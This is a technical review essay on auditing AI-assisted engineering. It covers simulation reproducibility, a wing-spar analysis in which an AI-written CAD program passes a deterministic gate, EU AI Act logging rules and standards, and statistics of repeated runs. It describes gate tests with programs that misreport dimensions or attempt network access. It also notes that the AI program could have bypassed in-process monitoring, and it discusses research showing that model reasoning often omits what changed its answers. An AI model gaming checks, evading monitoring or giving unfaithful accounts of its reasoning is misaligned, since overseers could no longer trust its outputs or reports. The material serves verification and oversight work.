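In *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simulated robot produces the same audit log. The robot arm picks up a red cup, carries it across a table and puts it on a tray. A gate checks each command before the simulator executes it. At the end of a run, the software puts the log into canonical form without the clock times and hashes it. Qin and colleagues call the audit chain stable if every run has the same hash.

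The same script ran 1,000 times with the same seed in each of two versions of the simulation. In the first, the simulator calculated the contact forces between the gripper and the cup. The 1,000 logs had 584 different hashes, and the most common one appeared seven times. In the second, the software fixed the cup to the gripper while the arm carried it, so contact forces couldn't move it. All 1,000 logs had the same hash. This version also gave matching hashes on a second computer with a different operating system.

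Equal hashes here show only that the software logged the same decisions; the physics could still have differed. The log contains commands and gate decisions but no contact forces, and it rounds the cup's position to the nearest millimetre. In another test, Qin and colleagues moved the moments of grasping and release by up to ten simulation steps in either direction, and the hash didn't change in any of 1,400 runs. They present this as a sign of robustness, which it is, but it also means that the hash can't reveal timing differences of that size.

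If the cooling loop's harness hashed only "admitted" and "accepted", runs with peaks of 86.2 and 89.9 °C would have the same hash. The harness should therefore hash the decisions and the physical state separately. If the decisions match and the states don't, the auditor knows that the variation didn't affect the outcome this time.

Qin and colleagues attribute the 584 hashes to the contact calculation. Changing the time step made no difference, so it is probably not the cause. But they assume the contact calculation was the only source of variation and don't test it separately. A contact calculation that does its additions in a fixed order gives the same result for the same input, so they don't establish what differed between runs with the same seed. Saving the complete state just before the grasp and repeating that one step would have been a more direct test.

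Fixing the cup to the gripper also means the robot can't drop it. That is fine for the method's purpose, which was to test whether the gate and the log work. Qin and colleagues warn against using it to test grip or to predict how a real robot will behave. An operator who used it to judge whether a proposed grip is safe would get perfectly repeatable runs that leave out the main hazard, dropping the cup.

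### Finding the first step that differs

The following procedure would prepare the cooling loop's simulator for an exact rerun:

1. Give each component its own random generator. The harness can compute each seed by hashing the manifest's noise seed together with the component's name, so that adding a sensor doesn't change the pump's random numbers.
2. Fix the time step, and make each component wait until the others have finished the current step. All components should use simulated time, because code that follows the real clock behaves differently on a slower computer.
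3. Pin the container by its digest, and keep the hardware the same too. A container doesn't fix the processor, the GPU, its driver or the load from other programs, so the operator should record these separately, along with the number of threads.
4. Hash the complete state after every step and save a full checkpoint every 100 steps. The state includes the position of each random generator in its sequence. The ten-minute simulation has 6,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the hashes take up about 192 kilobytes.
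5. Before relying on the setup, run the simulation twice, starting the program afresh each time, and compare the hashes.
6. If they differ, find the first step at which they do, and compare the components' outputs at that step.

Two runs will expose a simulator that varies every time, but will probably miss one that varies rarely. In a preliminary test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, while three deviated by around 10 cm or more. At that rate, two runs would both look normal more than 99 percent of the time, and even 100 runs would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. An operator would need about 1,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If that takes too long, the operator should do at least some of the runs under the heaviest expected load, where variation is more likely. For driving simulators, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking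 at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.

The engineers can find the first difference between the two runs by comparing all 6,000 hashes from the beginning, which takes almost no time. A binary search can miss it in a damped system, where the states may differ for a while and then become identical again. The engineers can then load the last checkpoint before the difference and repeat the steps that follow. If the cause is thread timing, they may have to repeat them many times before the difference appears.

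Osikowicz and colleagues searched for the first difference in the same way, comparing what the driving software received and did at each step. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs had diverged by the third set of sensor data, which suggests the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scene. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them in the first or second set. Their comparison measured the angle between lists of numbers, so unlike a comparison of hashes, it would miss a change that scaled every number in a list equally.

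The cooling loop's engineers should therefore start by comparing the hashes of the initial state. If they differ, the cause may be a starting value drawn at random without a fixed seed, or a component that starts before the others are ready. After correcting the cause, the engineers have to run the comparison again, because an early difference can hide a later one with another cause.

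## An AI-written part model in a wing-spar stress analysis

Most of the studies so far tested one or two audit measures at a time. The wing-spar study by Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast appears to be the fullest published example of many such measures working together in one engineering run. In it, an AI model wrote a program that draws part of an aircraft wing, and conventional software then calculated whether the part would be strong enough.

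Tan audited the records of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026, and found that none of the 22 items had all the evidence it needed. Checks that the records presented as formal or statistical verification were human judgements that nobody had written down. These gaps didn't mean the engineering was wrong. The solver's forces had balanced almost perfectly, for instance, but the records cited no evidence that the solver was valid for the job. Tan then set the rules in advance and ran the analysis again.

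### The spar and its 17 units of work

A spar is the main beam inside a wing. This one is a 2.4-metre segment of aluminium alloy, fixed at the root and free at the tip. It has two flat flanges joined by an upright web. The web has four holes to save weight and three stiffeners on one side. The computer model represents the flanges, web and stiffeners as six flat surfaces and treats their thickness as a number.

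Tan applied loads at the tip to bend the spar in both directions. The positive loads were the limit load and an ultimate load 1.5 times as large. In the negative direction, the two loads were 0.4 and 0.6 times the positive limit load.

Tan divided the work into 17 units and decided for each one whether AI could take part and who or what would accept the result.

| Arrangement | Units |
|---|---|
| AI output has to pass a deterministic gate | 1: the program that draws the spar |
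| Conventional software does the work without AI | 6: meshing, writing and checking the solver's input files, solving, extracting results, applying the criteria, assembling the report's numbers |
| AI supplies a draft or artefact, and Tan accepts, revises or rejects it | 4: the spar's dimensions, the aspects of the geometry that the gate doesn't measure, the acceptance criteria, the report's text |
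| AI advises and Tan decides | 6: load cases, mesh adequacy, analysis adequacy, interpretation, the response to unresolved criteria, the final review |

The study didn't use the framework's other two arrangements. One excludes AI from a unit entirely. The other is a statistical gate, which admits AI output based on a measured error rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of admitted results are wrong, an engineer would need about 299 admitted cases with no errors, and a one-off spar analysis doesn't produce that many.

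### The freeze and the prompt

Before the model wrote anything, Tan recorded hashes of the inputs in a manifest with 61 entries. The entries cover the geometry, loads and material data, the acceptance criteria, the analysis plans, the software environment, and the code of the gate, the mesher and the program that applies the criteria. Tan also pinned the solver, CalculiX 2.23, by the hash of its binary, the compiled file that runs. This is stricter than pinning the version number, because two people can compile the same version differently.

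Claude Opus 5.5 received the frozen prompt word for word, with no earlier conversation in its context. It had no access to the gate's code, any later results, or the reference program, which was a version of the spar program that an engineer had adopted for testing the gate. The reply took 39.7 seconds, and the record contains hashes of both the prompt and the program.

### The gate and its tests

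The gate never reads the program's code to judge it. It runs the program and measures the part that comes out:

1. It gives the program 120 seconds and watches for forbidden behaviour, such as using the network.
2. It requires exactly one geometry file, in the common STEP format, with metres as the unit.
3. It opens this file in a new process, separate from the one that ran the program.
4. It makes 23 checks, including the number of faces, the outlines of the flanges and the positions and radii of the holes. Lengths have to be right to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

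If any condition failed, the model would get the original prompt again with a list of the failures, up to a total of three attempts. After three failed attempts, an engineer's program would have to pass the same gate. If that failed too, the work would stop and Tan would record this.

Tan tested the gate on 32 cases before the run. According to the paper's main text, they "reproduced every expected decision", but the supplement shows that only 25 had an expected decision. For the other seven, Tan only recorded what happened. In the 25, the gate admitted four correct programs, refused 18 bad ones and reported three that failed to produce a usable file. Fifteen of the bad programs were altered copies of the reference program. One moved a hole by a millimetre. Another moved a hole but printed the correct overall dimensions, and the gate refused it because it measures the file and ignores what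 the program prints. The other three bad programs tried to use the network, write outside their folder or start another process.

These are good tests of the errors Tan thought of, but they don't prove that the gate catches every error. So Tan says that engineering evidence, not formal proof, supports the gate's soundness.

The model's first program ran in 39.2 seconds and passed all 23 checks, so the fallback was never needed. The gate had failed to start once before because someone entered a wrong file path. Tan kept this in the record as an invalid run and didn't count it as an attempt. This was right, because an auditor who found an unexplained earlier run might suspect a hidden refusal.

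Tan then reviewed what the gate hadn't measured and accepted the geometry with limitations. Tan noted that the program contained backup code it didn't need in the frozen environment, but left the code alone because the rules allowed changes only through the retry procedure. If Tan had edited it by hand, the analysis would have used a program that had never passed the gate.

One admitted part is almost no evidence of the AI model's reliability, because a model whose programs pass only 5 percent of the time could still pass on a single try. Measuring reliability requires testing the model on many different parts. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) introduces a suitable benchmark of 50 prompts, each with pass/fail criteria for the solver's output.

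### From the geometry to the solver

The rest of the calculation used no further AI output. A script first checked that the geometry came from the admitted program and had passed the gate. Without this lineage check, someone could have substituted a different geometry file after the gate approved the original. The script then divided the spar's surfaces into triangles at three levels of fineness, with 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 triangles.

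Tan repeated the meshing on the same computer and got identical hashes at all three levels, but didn't try a second computer. *FeaGPT* (2025), a paper on an AI system for this kind of analysis, also reports identical meshes for repeated configurations with the same meshing software, Gmsh.

Another script wrote 21 input files for the solver:

- 12 for ordinary stress calculations, covering three meshes and four loads
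- 6 for buckling
- 2 that repeated a buckling calculation with double the load, as a check on the method
- 1 for a nonlinear calculation, which allows for the way the spar's changing shape affects its response

When Tan regenerated the files, every byte matched. A separate program made at least 33 checks on each file, and the solver could start only after all 21 files had passed. The solver completed all 21 jobs without recording an error or a warning. In the 12 ordinary stress calculations, the loads and root reactions balanced within the limits Tan had set.

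### Why low stresses did not pass

The highest stress that counted towards the criteria was 246.5 megapascals (MPa), in the flange. The alloy starts to deform permanently at 469 MPa, so the spar seemed to have ample margin. But the criteria also required the stress to have converged, meaning that it had nearly stopped changing as the mesh became finer. Tan measured this as

*c* = |fine − medium| / |fine|

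and allowed a change of 5 percent for stresses and 1 percent for displacements and buckling factors. The results for the positive direction, with the stresses and displacement at ultimate load, were:

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of the tip | 31.351 mm | 31.354 mm | 0.01% | 1% |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stress in the web | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% |
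| Stress in the flange | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% |
| Stress in the stiffeners | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% |

In an idealized model, the stress at a sharp corner can keep rising as the triangles shrink, so the result depends partly on the mesh. Tan had expected this at the root and had excluded the first 20 centimetres from the flange measurement. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, in the corner where the load enters the spar, which the exclusion didn't cover.

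The program that applies the criteria therefore returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, and Tan's rules referred them to human judgement. The four findings aren't independent, because the ordinary stress calculations are linear and the results for the other loads are scaled copies of the same result, with the same 25.9 percent change in the flange.

Tan could have excluded the tip as well after seeing the numbers. A later calculation that left out 20 centimetres at both ends gave 179.4 and 179.7 MPa, a change of about 0.2 percent. Tan published this as an explanation but didn't use it to change the verdict, which would have stood anyway because the stiffener stresses still changed by 13 percent after a similar exclusion around their joints. Tan recorded the stresses as unresolved, left the design unchanged and left any better rule for a new version, to be settled before another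 run.

The spar met both buckling criteria. It would buckle at 4.8 times the reference load in one direction and 12.1 times in the other, and the project required 1.5. Both factors assume a perfectly shaped spar and depend on how sideways movement of the tip is constrained in the model.

Before any analysis, Tan had also decided that the comparison with the nonlinear calculation would need judgement whatever the numbers were. The model connects the load to the tip with a simplified rigid link, and nobody had shown that this link works for larger rotations. The two calculations agreed within the 5 percent limit, which a more relaxed rule would have counted as a pass. But the nonlinear run had an imbalance of about 0.02 percent in its turning forces, almost exactly what the simplification should cause.

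Twelve of the 17 units ended with a "pass", three went to judgement, and the label didn't apply to the other two. The unit that applied the criteria passed because it applied them correctly, even though most of the criteria did not pass. Quoting "12 passes and no failures" would therefore give the wrong impression of what the study found about the spar.

### Auditing the record

The record of the model's input is good but incomplete. Tan sent the prompt inside an "envelope", an additional instruction to reply only in text, but the supplement doesn't include the envelope's wording. The supplement gives hashes of the prompt and the program but not their text.

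Before the gate, AI had also suggested the first values for the spar's dimensions and helped to draft the acceptance criteria. Tan adopted both, but the supplement gives a model name and a prompt hash only for the program. The gate therefore measured an AI-written part against dimensions that AI had first suggested. It can show that the part matches those dimensions, but Tan had to judge whether they were sensible.

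The only evidence of which AI model was used is Tan's request for "claude-opus-5-5", because the interface didn't return a model name to compare with it.

The plan also specified "High" for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks and writes, but the interface offered no way to enforce it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* says that users can set the level in each request to the Messages API, and that Claude Opus 5.5 otherwise runs at "medium". Tan's run may therefore have used one level less than planned. This doesn't weaken the case for admitting the part, because the gate measures the part itself, regardless of how it was produced. It would matter for estimating how often Opus 5.5 passes the gate, and Tan rightly warns against using the run as evidence of performance at "High".

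The evidence that the frozen files stayed the same also has a gap. According to Tan's final report, all 61 entries still matched after the run, but nobody kept the output of that check. Tan hashed the files again on 2 October 2026, and all 61 matched, as did the solver. This later check can't rule out that someone changed a file for the run and restored it afterward, although nothing suggests that this happened. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system that lets AI agents use genome-writing tools, handles this better because anyone with a clean copy of its files can recompute the hashes with one command, so the evidence doesn't depend on a saved report.

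Tan also reports no outside timestamp for the manifest, so its hashes can't prove that the rules came before the run. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same weakness in its hashed plan. A witness would have closed this gap. The outcome is some evidence that the stress rule came first, since someone who wrote it afterwards to get a pass would be unlikely to have left out the tip. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) offers a useful example for a rerun with a new rule. Each of its manifests identifies the one it replaces, so a reader can see when a rule changed.

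The solver ran each job only once, so Tan showed that the meshes and input files are reproducible, but not that the stresses are. Rerunning the jobs is the most obvious missing test, because the input files already exist and no new engineering decisions would be needed. The nonlinear run produced more than a gigabyte of output, too much for the planned software to read. Tan instead ran the software on an exact excerpt, after confirming on a small example that this gave the same result. An auditor should ask for the code that cut the excerpt.

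The AI-written program wasn't isolated from the operating system. The gate monitored it from inside the same process, so a program that bypassed the monitoring might have altered other files. The gate detected no forbidden behaviour, and the later hash check makes a lasting change to the frozen files unlikely.

The largest weakness is that one person did nearly all the judging. Tan led the study, approved the dimensions and the criteria, reviewed the gate's code, interpreted the results and accepted the finished study. If Tan misunderstood how the load enters the spar, the mistake could affect the criteria, the review of the results and the final acceptance. Involving a second engineer might reduce this risk, which more hashes wouldn't do.

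Tan claims only that someone can carry out such a workflow once, with AI output entering through declared routes, and that rules fixed in advance can stop a favourable number from counting as a pass. The published figures support this, and a reader can recompute the 25.9 percent from the two flange stresses. Tan doesn't claim that the spar is safe, that the process would satisfy a regulator, that the model is reliable or that the results would repeat on another computer. Tan also doesn't claim that AI saved time, because nobody did the same analysis by hand for comparison.

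## What laws and engineering standards require

A regulator's requirements in a case like the wing spar would depend on what the AI does. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from certain AI systems that firms sell or put into use. Older engineering standards apply to the software, tools and simulations behind a product, whether a person or an AI proposed the design.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

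Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people notice when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor it.

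The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events serve the purposes in Article 12, and it would be hard to justify logging only the final valve command for a cooling loop.

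Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Other laws can require longer retention. The auditor of the cooling loop arrives after six months, so an operator who kept logs only for the legal minimum might already have deleted the log of decision 412.

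A firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties for that system. The cooling loop's operator therefore couldn't leave the logging to the model's developer. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Article 11 and Annex IV separately require technical documentation. The provider has to write it before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years afterwards. It describes the design, the software versions and the test procedures, and it includes test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. For a system that its developers tested in simulation, this duty may matter more than Article 12, because the test evidence has to be kept for ten years and the operating logs for only six months.

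### When a simulation tool falls under the Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Older guides, including the one from Help Net Security, still give August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is unclear.

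Annex III includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, and AI systems that serve as their safety components, if the product needs a third-party assessment.

The position of a cooling-loop system would therefore depend on its purpose and surroundings:

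| What the AI system is for | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Engineers try out valve settings in a simulator with no link to a plant | Probably not high-risk |
| It protects people from overheating in a public heating network | High-risk under Annex III, from 2 December 2027 |
| It is a safety component of a medical device | High-risk under Annex I, from 2 August 2028 |
| It is a safety component of an industrial machine | Comparable duties through the Machinery Regulation, planned for 2 August 2028 |
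| It is part of a car, train or aircraft | Mainly the law of that sector |

Two of these rows have further conditions. For medical devices and similar products, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to identify these cases, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For machinery, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, into the Machinery Regulation under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

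The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only optimises performance or automates a task. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that under the Commission's guidance a system can also qualify because its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its stated purpose. A model that adjusts the valve to save energy seems to have no safety function, but it could still qualify if a wrong setting could burst a pipe next to a walkway. In that case, the operator shouldn't assume the model is exempt because the manual describes its purpose as "energy optimisation".

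Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. Having an operator approve every valve move therefore wouldn't exempt a high-risk system from the rules. The guidelines also treat linked systems that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a firm couldn't avoid the rules by presenting the model as an adviser and the gate as a separate product.

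The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A simulated run during development therefore needs no Article 12 log. If the developer later sells the system as a high-risk system and relies on the run as evidence, the run belongs in the technical documentation.

In the wing-spar case, the AI model wrote a drawing program and did not become part of the wing. The logging duties would probably not apply to the model, even though the spar is critical to safety.

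### Two unfinished logging standards

The Act sets goals and leaves the methods to standards. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. It may comply another way, but then it must show that it meets the requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard under the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. There is no harmonised standard for logging yet.

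The European draft is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, submitted it to its members on 28 May 2026 for a twelve-week vote and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to use a system's automatic logs to reconstruct a sufficient account of how it was functioning. The account has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Including the manifest's hash in each log entry would help verify the version, though a reliable version number might work as well.

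The draft's examples of events include changes in sensor values, alarm states, prediction accuracy, data quality and security status. An expected change that does not occur also counts as an event. For example, a valve in the cooling loop might stay at 40 percent after a command to move to 55, and a log that records only changes that occur would omit this event.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, CEN also requires the provider to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. For slow damage, such as corrosion from coolant that was too hot for years, that could be far longer than six months.

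The other draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard links it to the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, still lists the European adoption as a project.

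*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft clause by clause. It says the draft's logging covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The draft is most specific about errors, calling for the error code, severity, failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with times and component names. This matches the advice to log refused proposals and unreadable replies. The draft sets no fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure that firms can adapt.

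*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and version numbers is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody actually exercised. This is a sound practical point, since an "approved" entry doesn't show whether the operator looked at the proposal. But the paper's stronger claim, that ordinary logs don't conform to Article 12, is a legal interpretation. Article 12 doesn't mention delegation or the quality of oversight for systems like the cooling loop, and no logging standard is final yet.

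### Tools and configuration in airborne software

DO-330 is the aviation standard for qualifying the software tools that developers use. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Tan notes that the required level of qualification depends on the tool's potential impact and on how critical the supported software is. A tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software must meet stricter requirements than one that could only fail to detect an error.

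The record for a qualified tool states what the tool must do in its intended use, how the developer tested this, and which version and environment the tests covered. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-330 in an advisory circular, so following it is an accepted way to comply but not a legal requirement.

A language model that writes code for a flight computer needs no qualification if engineers verify the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. If an automatic gate replaces part of that verification, the gate must be qualified. This helps users of language models, because a hosted model that changes without notice would be very hard to qualify. It also means that the most detailed evidence should concern the gate. The gate tests in the wing-spar case are a step toward such evidence, but DO-330 concerns software for aircraft, not the shape of a spar, and Tan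 warns that validation evidence alone is not formal qualification.

The configuration management rules in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, require developers to identify every item, control changes to it and archive it. One index lists the parts of the software, and another lists the tools and environment used to produce it. Together the indexes resemble the run manifest. Developers must also be able to regenerate the executable program for an investigation or a later change.

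An older version of the standard, DO-178B (1992), allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Most hosted language models would not meet that requirement, even if a run were replayed successfully.

### Credibility of the simulation

Other standards cover the credibility of the simulator, which the AI Act's logging rules do not address. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, has a scale for rating credibility. Its factors include verification, validation, input data quality, the uncertainty of the results and the model's history of use.

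NASA's standard also requires anyone reporting a result to decision-makers to include its uncertainty and warn about unmet acceptance criteria, broken assumptions and error messages from the run. A count of passed units from the wing-spar study would not be enough on its own. For the cooling loop, "86.2 °C, accepted" would need a statement of how far the simulated peak might be from the real one.

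ASME V&V 10, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of solid structures, so it is the closest match to the spar. It separates verification, which checks whether the software solves the equations correctly and accurately enough, from validation, which compares the model with physical experiments. Tan's comparison of three meshes is a form of verification. Validation would require measurements on a real spar or a similar structure, which logs and hashes cannot replace.

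### Machine learning in aircraft and automated driving

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses machine learning in a concept paper, Issue 02 of which dates from 2024. The paper distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team. According to Tan, it grades applications by the system's function and the authority the person retains. Its objectives include recording the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. A joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to define how developers build machine-learning components, but it is still a draft.

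Both documents concern machine learning inside an aviation system, not an engineer asking a chatbot for a spar geometry. The ordinary rules still apply to a part designed that way.

Rules for automated driving come closer to requiring an audit of simulated runs. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record when the system starts, asks the driver to take over or detects a collision. The manufacturer must protect this data against manipulation. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets more specific requirements for simulators than Article 12 does. Manufacturers who offer simulated tests as evidence must show that their simulation tools are credible, store the version they used and be able to trace the results to it.

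### Hashes, replay and reruns against the rules

| Measure | Where the rules stand |
|---|---|
| Automatic event log | Required for high-risk systems under the AI Act, once its duties apply |
| Six months of storage | The minimum under the Act |
| Dated and signed test reports | Required in the Act's technical documentation |
| Record of software versions | Required in the Act's technical documentation, and in more detail by DO-178C and the EU driving rules |
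| Evidence that the simulator suits its purpose | Expected by NASA, ASME and the EU driving rules |
| File hashes and a manifest | One way to identify versions |
| Hash chain, signatures or a witness | One way to protect a log; Article 12 doesn't mention them |
| Replay from stored model replies | Not a requirement of the AI Act or the older standards |
| Bit-identical rerun of a language model | Not a requirement of the AI Act or the older standards |

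The row on hash chains is where vendors are most likely to overstate the law. Article 12 is mainly about which events the log captures, and signing the log doesn't determine that. The Help Net Security article acknowledges that Article 12 doesn't say "tamper-proof", but claims that any chain of signatures made with a key outside the agent's control will satisfy Article 12's purpose. Its author is building a product of this kind. Protection against tampering is still worth having, and the future standard will probably require some form of it, since CEN's draft has a clause on protecting logs.

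Ordinary development tools can cover much of the rest. *Record-Keeping*, from aai-institute, suggests serving the purposes of Article 12 with logs of model calls, experiment tracking, data versioning and a unique identifier for each run, though a firm could choose other tools.

Article 12 doesn't mention the model's raw replies, but without them a provider may be unable to explain a dangerous command, so the general duty could require storing them in practice. A replay needs the same replies, so it takes little extra work to add once the log is complete. An exact rerun of the model, however, can require dedicated hardware for years, so an operator shouldn't promise one on the assumption that the AI Act demands it. If a customer or the firm's own safety case depends on an exact rerun, the contract should say so and specify the hardware, the software and who pays to keep them running.

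## What a complete and reproducible record does not show

Suppose the cooling loop's operator exceeds these rules' requirements. The log of decision 412 is complete, a witness holds its hash, and a second run reproduces the 86.2 °C result bit for bit. The record still covers only what the software did, not how the plant behaves. The coolant in the real plant could reach 92.2 °C after the same command.

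### Errors that repeat exactly

In this case, the plant description lists a pump flow that the real, worn pump no longer reaches, so the simulated coolant carries away too much heat in every run.

The error of a simulated result has a constant part and a random part. Averaging *n* runs divides the random part by √*n* but leaves the constant part unchanged. If a simulator's results are 6 °C too low on average and single runs scatter by 0.3 °C, the average of 100 runs scatters by 0.03 °C but is still about 6 °C too low. Bit-identical runs have no scatter, so their results can look even more certain.

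Only evidence from outside the simulator can reveal the wrong flow. The operator could open the real valve from 40 to 55 percent at a safe temperature, measure the peak and compare it with a simulation of the same conditions. Agreement at 70 °C is weak evidence of agreement at 89 °C, particularly if some of the coolant starts to boil between those temperatures. The operator therefore also has to state the range the measurements cover.

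The verdict can be wrong even if the simulator is perfect. The acceptance rule applies the 90 °C limit to the coolant as it leaves the machine. If the rule exists to prevent boiling, it should apply to the hottest point, which may be in a narrow channel inside the machine. Every rerun applies the same rule at the same outlet, so rerunning the simulation cannot reveal the problem. Someone has to start from the hazard and work out which quantity the rule should limit. In the wing-spar analysis, Tan's convergence rule stopped a low stress from counting as a pass, but that rule also checks only the calculation.

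Repeatability does help once someone has found the error. After correcting the pump flow, the engineers can rerun every stored decision and list the verdicts that change. With a poor record, they could not tell which old results were wrong.

### What 300 passes are worth

Repeating the same run in a repeatable simulator adds no evidence that the loop is reliable. Zhou's formula for passed model checks also applies to successful runs. After *n* independent passes, the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95 percent confidence. For 300 independent passes, that bound is about 1 percent. But if an operator ran decision 412 in a repeatable simulator 300 times, the last 299 runs had to end the same way as the first, so all 300 count as one sample and the bound is 95 percent.

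| Test, with no failures | Independent cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, 300 identical runs | 1 | 95% |
| 30 scenarios, ten identical runs of each | 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 independent scenarios, one run of each | 300 | 1.0% |

Runs of one scenario can also be similar without being identical. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5 percent.

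What counts as a sample depends on the claim. Suppose an auditor sends the request from decision 412 to the language model 300 times at a temperature above 0, and the gate admits every reply. If the replies are independent, they support a 1 percent bound on the failure rate for that request, with the coolant at 84 °C and the valve at 40 percent, but they provide no evidence about a jammed valve at 88 °C. Likewise, 300 independent scenarios from mild spring days bound the failure rate only for such days.

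If one run fails, the operator needs about 473 runs to support the same 1 percent bound. Discarding the failed run as "invalid" and reporting 300 clean ones would give a bound that the data don't support. Even a 1 percent failure rate may be far too high. A loop that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so about three would fail each day.

Identical reruns are still good evidence of repeatability. If 300 reruns all match, the mismatch rate under those conditions is probably below 1 percent, though this rate does not measure how often the proposals fail.

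### Written reasoning and the cause of a proposal

Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can leave out what changed its answer. If a logged reply begins, "The coolant is warming, so the valve should open by 15 points," the warming coolant may not be the only reason for the proposal, or even the main one.

In the most common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models admit relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. That slightly simplifies the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the rate was often below 20 percent but averaged 25 percent for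 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are old, so the figures are a poor estimate for current ones. Even at 39 percent, the reasoning usually omitted a hint that had changed the answer.

The cooling loop's template might still contain the line "Last accepted setting: 55 percent" from an earlier test. The model could copy the 55 and then write a plausible paragraph about heat. An auditor who trusted the paragraph would check the heat calculation and miss the leftover line.

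Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard ones, which for the cooling loop would be:

- **Early answering.** Ask for a setting without any reasoning. If the model still proposes 55 percent, it may not have needed the reasoning.
- **Errors.** Change "warming" to "cooling" in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the reasoning drives the proposal, the setting should change.
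- **Paraphrasing.** Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The setting should stay the same.
- **Filler.** Replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the model still proposes 55 percent, the content of the reasoning wasn't necessary.

Replies vary even without the change, so each test needs many replies with and without it. Some tests also need a model that will continue from edited reasoning, which is easiest to arrange with open weights.

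The research literature doesn't give clear guidance on which models to trust. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* says the 2023 experiments behind these tests, by Lanham and colleagues, found that larger models are generally more faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that larger models are less faithful. Lanham and colleagues' summary supports the second reading, since it reports less faithful reasoning in larger models on most of their tasks.

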